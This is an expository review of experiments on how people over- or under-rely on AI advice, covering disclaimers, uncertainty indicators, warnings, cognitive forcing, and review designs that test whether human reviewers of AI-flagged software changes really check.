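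The jar estimates show that making advice harder to use can increase under-reliance. When any movement towards the AI's figure counted as reliance, implying the answer cut over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%. People also spent nearly twice as long on this advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some may have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort. Under the strictest definition, which required people to adopt the AI's figure almost exactly, the disclaimer cut over-reliance from 32% to 21%, and highlighting raised under-reliance from 53% to 70%.

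Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they had rightly followed or rejected it. People who saw the disclaimer were a partial exception, because they gained less confidence from switching to a wrong answer than from switching to a right one. Misplaced confidence could matter a good deal in review, since an engineer who feels sure of a bad decision is unlikely to ask a colleague to check it.

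### Where to mark the doubt

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones, so a single confidence score may not show a reviewer which claim to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. In the study, 192 Americans received eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, four of which were correct. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. The last group saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each.

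| Uncertainty marked on | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Claims and the links between them | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Marking single words made people agree with the AI more overall, although a warning should make them agree less when the AI is wrong. The other two markings did not significantly change agreement, and none of the three improved accuracy.

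The diagram of claims had a different drawback. People who saw it clicked the links in the AI's answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without markings, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. The diagram did not increase over-reliance here, but people seem to have replaced some outside checking with reading the AI's own account of its doubts. That would be dangerous where only an outside source could reveal the error.

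Shading uncertain words reduced reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment but increased it in the other. Bo and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made them more likely to treat words shaded red as a reason to keep it. People who start with the AI's answer might instead assume the unshaded words had been verified. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

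Shaded words are also a poor guide to errors, because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is. A model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would fit equally well, yet give a false drug dose a high one. The other two markings used the model's own ratings of its uncertainty, and such ratings often understate the chance of error.

Another problem with confidence indicators is that people disagree about what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. For one user, "very confident" worked as an assurance term, because she took it to mean that the system had already verified its answer and she would not need to.

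The same researchers then showed 5,151 American users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one with a starting dose five times too high. The screenshots carried a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or no indicator, among other designs. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and of those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers averaged about 3.77 and wrong answers about 3.62. The confidence indicator therefore changed people's ratings about as much as the answer's actual accuracy did, whether or not the confidence was deserved.

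Both effects were small. The differences between designs disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Reviewers usually learn this only after deciding, if at all. Warren and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, so their experiment does not show how the indicators would affect over- or under-reliance.

As described earlier, verbal hedges have a mixed record. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers but warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

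### Warning people that the AI can err

A warning given before a task may work differently from a mark on each answer, because it can change how a person approaches the whole task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented medical task. Participants judged whether tissue samples were diseased by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation beside each, then 25 more without the AI. The AI was wrong on 10 of the first 60, all of which had the same mix of cells.

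In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

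| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced errors substantially in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the test, the warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. People who were warned and used the AI still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI. The warning therefore probably helps less than the second experiment suggests.

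Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The averages in their first experiment are consistent with this, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. They base this on the unwarned group doing significantly worse than people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which the experiment did not find.

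The warnings hardly affected errors on samples that the AI classified correctly, so they caused no visible under-reliance. But people could do this task almost perfectly by themselves, so someone who ignored good advice would usually reach the same answer. Distrusting the tool would do more harm if an engineer couldn't find a flaw without it.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

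Making people acknowledge a warning may not help either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 writers worked with AI versions of their own paragraphs. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up twice, and some versions of the pop-up warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. This is only indirect evidence about over-reliance, because a writer can notice a distortion and still like the result.

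### Whether warnings wear off

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, which is called alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues showed each participant their disclaimer on only four questions, and they acknowledge that it might lose its effect in the same way if people saw it more often.

Vicente and Matute's experiments offer a little evidence about shorter periods. In the first, students who had read "20% wrong" stayed about equally careful throughout, while those who had read nothing about accuracy made more errors in the second half of the assisted trials. In the third, errors rose in the second half for both the warned and unwarned groups. But people read the warning once, at the start of a task of about 15 minutes, so neither result shows what happens when the same sentence appears under every output for months.

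*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs that users familiar with AI ignore a warning banner at the top of an answer, but the evidence is very thin. Among 52 respondents, the average rating of the disclaimer's influence on opinions of AI-related text was 3.11 out of 5 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. One respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in the information, which is a plausible way for a warning to backfire.

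A general warning may also fail because it gives people no new information. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful, they marked "Verify the results" as helpful about four times as often as unhelpful, but "AI can make mistakes" only 1.5 times as often. Some wanted to know how to check an answer, or how often the AI is wrong.

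However, the wording people like doesn't necessarily make them more careful. The same respondents also liked phrases such as "rigorous testing" and "constantly improving", which could just as easily lead them to think checking is unnecessary.

### Rewriting "safe to deploy"

A better label would give the reviewer new information that she can use on the item in front of her. Suppose the tool for reviewing software changes currently prints "safe to deploy". The company could rewrite that label in five steps.

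The reworded label would start with what the tool checked: "Scanned 14 changed files for known flaw patterns." The engineer can compare this with the change and see whether it altered a 15th file. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle game, where a precise description of the AI's chosen piece helped people catch wrong placements without rejecting more correct ones.

The label then gives the result, "Found none," which is a finding instead of a verdict. In the crisis-call experiment, people followed findings less than recommendations, even when the advice was good. The company should therefore expect engineers to delay more of the sound changes as well as more of the flawed ones.

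The third part states what the tool did not check: "Did not scan the payment service, which uses this code." Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. A gap in a scan differs somewhat from a known weakness, but knowing about either helps the reviewer decide where to look. In the drug trial described earlier, a short note about what approval leaves unsettled also changed people's choices.

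The fourth part gives the false omission rate as a count: "In the last audit, 6 of 500 changes that passed this scan had a flaw." The experiment with "20% wrong" gives some support for stating an error rate. But 1.2% is so much lower than 20% that it could reassure engineers instead of making them careful. Reassurance may be reasonable for routine changes, where most checks would find nothing.

The share of flaws that the tool misses would be a worse figure to print, because a hurried engineer might read "misses 20% of flaws" to mean that a fifth of the cleared changes are bad.

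To find the rate, the company would need people to closely examine a random sample of cleared changes, because many flaws never cause a visible failure. Even then, 6 flawed changes in a sample of 500 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The estimate would also go out of date if the tool was modified or the mix of changes shifted.

The last part, "The release engineer decides whether to deploy", names who decides. It is meant to keep her from mistaking the tool's result for an approval somebody has already given. No known experiment has tested such a line, so the case for it depends on the distinction between a verdict and an approval. The line must also be true, because if she can only click "deploy", it assigns her responsibility for a choice she doesn't have.

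The complete label would read:

> This scan checked 14 changed files and found no known flaw patterns. It did not cover the payment service, which uses this code. In the last audit, 6 of 500 changes that passed this scan had a flaw. The release engineer decides whether to deploy.

Each of the first four parts has some experimental support, but the experiments used different tasks, and the parts might interfere with one another. For example, the reassuring audit figure could make the engineer less worried about the payment service.

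### Length, repetition and self-protection

The new label has 42 words instead of three. At about 240 words a minute, it takes more than ten seconds to read, so an engineer with 12 seconds for each change would have almost no time left to look at the code. She would probably stop reading the label. If she did read it, its length alone might make the result seem more reliable, as longer explanations did in the experiments on confident wording.

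The company could reduce the problem by showing only what differs from one change to the next, such as "No known flaw patterns in 14 files. Scan excluded the payment service." That takes about three seconds to read. The audit figure and the name of the person who decides could go at the top of the queue, where the engineer would see them once per session.

Shortening the label also helps address the objection that people ignore constant caveats. If every label excluded the payment service, engineers would soon skip that line as they would a standing disclaimer. Bo and colleagues mention showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. But engineers might then treat a label without a caveat as a promise that nothing is wrong, so the tool would have to be good at detecting when it is likely to fail.

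The objection that vendors add disclaimers to protect themselves is harder to answer. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every output, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose which one to check, but after a failure the vendor can say it gave a warning. Blanchard and colleagues think this legal protection is limited and cite the Air Canada case. That case is only partly relevant, because the airline's main defences did not rely on a disclaimer.

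A specific label exposes the vendor to more risk than a disclaimer does, because an investigator can check whether the tool scanned 14 files. A vendor could still abuse such a label by listing everything imaginable as unchecked. Even an honest label can shift blame onto the engineer, who can no longer say she didn't know the payment service was unchecked, though she may have had no time to check it.

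## Which review procedures keep the human's judgement independent?

As well as changing the label, a company can change what the reviewer must do before she accepts an item, so that her judgement doesn't simply repeat the AI's.

A second check adds most when it fails on different items from the first. Suppose a tool marks 20% of flawed software changes "safe", and an engineer working alone would miss 30% of flaws. If her misses are independent of the tool's, only 6% of flaws get past both. If she accepts half of the "safe" labels without looking, 13% do. If she accepts them all, 20% do, and her review adds nothing. The 6% is optimistic, because people and tools probably find some of the same flaws hard to detect.

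### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick, habitual decision and push the person to reason about it. Doctors were already using checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 Americans pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

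In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the first of the three forcing designs, people had to answer before they saw the suggestion. In the second they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
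|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing, so under-reliance offset some of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works better than waiting for it or asking for it.

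People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.64), though no more difficult. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use the system again, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless report a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, because the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. Trusting people might do worst in those cases under any design.

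### Later tests with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared two ways for doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4 on difficult cases. Some of the 70 American doctors could use the AI from the start. Others answered first, then read the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two. The doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points.

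The doctors who answered first scored only 75% before they saw the AI's output, and the AI alone did at least as well as either group. An independent first opinion is less useful when the AI diagnoses more accurately than the doctor. It may still protect the doctor in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan once without the AI.

The trial also showed how the AI's judgement can lose its independence. Doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues found signs that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore send the AI only the case.

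Making people wait for AI help doesn't ensure that they use the time to think. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write essays about the four-day working week. For one group, the AI would write text only once the draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A second group got the same access after the same delay, whatever they had written. Of the 60 people in the second group who got access before they finished, only 22 had written a position and an argument when they got it, and 16 had written nothing.

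Even so, the delay alone reduced copying. Text taken word for word from the AI made up 25% of the final essays in the delay group, 27% in the group that had to make an argument, and 47% in the group that had full access from the start. Everyone then judged, without AI, a set of passages, half of which contained errors. The people who had to make an argument finished faster than those who had only waited, but they were not clearly better at spotting the flawed passages. Su and colleagues recruited the delay group later, so they did not randomly assign people between those two conditions.

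Deciding before seeing the AI's output takes time that reviewers may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who started an essay alone tended to do better than those who started with AI when they had enough time, but worse when they didn't. An engineer with two hours to review 600 changes has 12 seconds for each, so she would probably gain nothing from a rule to decide first. If a proper first judgement took five minutes, she could make only 24 in that time, so the company would have to reserve the rule for the riskiest changes.

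Another kind of cognitive forcing makes people answer questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A control group answered no questions.

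Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered them did significantly better only than people who answered the what-if questions, not than the control group. A separate regression puts their accuracy below the control group's. It also shows higher accuracy on tasks with errors, the reverse of the other results, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Participants rated the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted flawed work most often, so their opinions were no better as a guide.

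When the output is text, people can also combine their own answer with the AI's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used an AI to write replies to questions about company benefits, with a reference document to check against. Forcing functions improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the AI invented facts. Some people wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's text to it, even where the two conflicted.

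### When only disagreement costs effort

Asking reviewers for extra work can backfire if they can avoid it by agreeing with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to mark each figure right or wrong. Others also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked one wrong.

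People who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at telling right from wrong.

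Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement, but fewer rejections don't prove that people paid less attention. Some may have looked for the correct value, found that it matched the AI's, and dropped a mistaken objection. Fewer rejections would still be dangerous wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. An engineer who can accept a change with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it has the same reason to agree.

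A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer avoids this problem, because she does the work whether or not she then agrees. Where corrections are necessary, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the items and another correct the rejected ones. A company could also ask reviewers to add a short note to every decision, including acceptances, saying what they checked, though the experiment tested neither idea.

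People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. About 1,200 participants had completed a survey of these attitudes at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. Scepticism helped here because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. It could lower accuracy in a queue where only one item in a hundred is wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

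### Evidence, warnings and responsibility

A reviewer can't judge independently if she sees only the AI's conclusion. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read the reasons for its uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used.

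In this study, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In earlier studies cited in the paper, people clicked links to outside sources only 10 to 28% of the time. The documents in this study opened on the same screen, which probably helped. An automatic checker could make evidence similarly easy to reach by attaching the relevant part of a coding agent's log to each doubtful claim.

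Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. People relied on correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence for people's ability to evaluate the verdicts. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, or whether people would have done better with the evidence and no verdict.

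Telling people to check an AI's output is easier than redesigning the screen, but it may not improve their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI's ratings. Each person did this twice, and the ratings contained three planted errors each time. One group read a warning that such systems make errors. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

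The warned group checked more in some respects. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. The group that read about responsibility did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

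Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may improve decisions only when people must answer for how they decided, not just for the result. If so, requiring an engineer to record which files she read might help more than reminding her that she will answer for any failure.

### Who holds the power to approve

According to GitHub's documentation in 2025, Copilot, the AI reviewer on GitHub's site for storing and reviewing code, could comment on a change but could not approve it or formally request changes. Its reviews therefore did not count towards the approvals that a project required and could not block a release. CodeRabbit, a competing product, had an optional setting that year that made its AI approve a change once developers had resolved its comments. Both companies update their products often, so these rules may have changed.

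If the AI can comment but not approve, a flawed change it marks "safe" isn't released until a person approves it. If the AI's result triggers the release, replacing "approved" with "no known flaws found" changes what the engineer believes about the change, but it is still released if she does nothing. A project that requires two approvals and counts the AI's as one of them also loses one person's review, whatever word the AI uses.

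A company can let the AI make only the decision where a mistake does less harm. For example, it could let the AI block a software change but not approve one, so that the AI's mistakes would cause only delays. American laws on health insurance do the opposite, letting an AI approve coverage but not deny it.

Withholding the power to approve from an AI tool doesn't make the person who holds it use it well. If an engineer always approves what Copilot has praised, its comments have the same effect as approvals. Her authority to refuse is also weak if her manager questions every delay but never asks about an approval. European courts have looked for authority to refuse when deciding whether human review is more than a formality, but a company can formally grant that authority without anyone using it.

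### Testing whether anyone is checking

Review times can show that a review was too short to be a real check, as with the 1.2 seconds that doctors at Cigna reportedly spent on each denial. They are much less useful for judging whether a longer review was any good. Participants in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds on each figure after the first three, and they spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones. Their total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

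Override rates are just as hard to interpret. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. They may have been careless, or most of the alerts may have been useless. Similarly, a low override rate could mean that reviewers agree with an excellent AI or that they aren't checking its output.

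A company can resolve this by planting errors, because it then knows which items the reviewer should reject. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and record how often screeners notice them. If an engineer caught 30 of 50 planted flaws, her catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. At that rate, she would stop about six of the 10 bad changes in the earlier batch of 865 marked "safe" and let about four through.

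Experienced specialists need such tests too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82% to 46%.

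The planted errors must be as hard to find as real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A company that planted only typing mistakes would badly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors.

Planting errors might also help reviewers stay alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding 20 flawed changes to 1,000 that already contain 12 would raise the flawed share from 1.2% to 3.1%. Flaws would still be rare, so the effect on attention might be small, and each planted flaw takes time to review. The company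 must also make sure its software removes every planted flaw before release, even if the reviewer approves it.

Planting flaws in the changes that engineers review can show whether their workload allows a real check. If engineers catch most of the flaws when they have five minutes for each change but few when they have 12 seconds, the company should reduce the review quota before it blames them.
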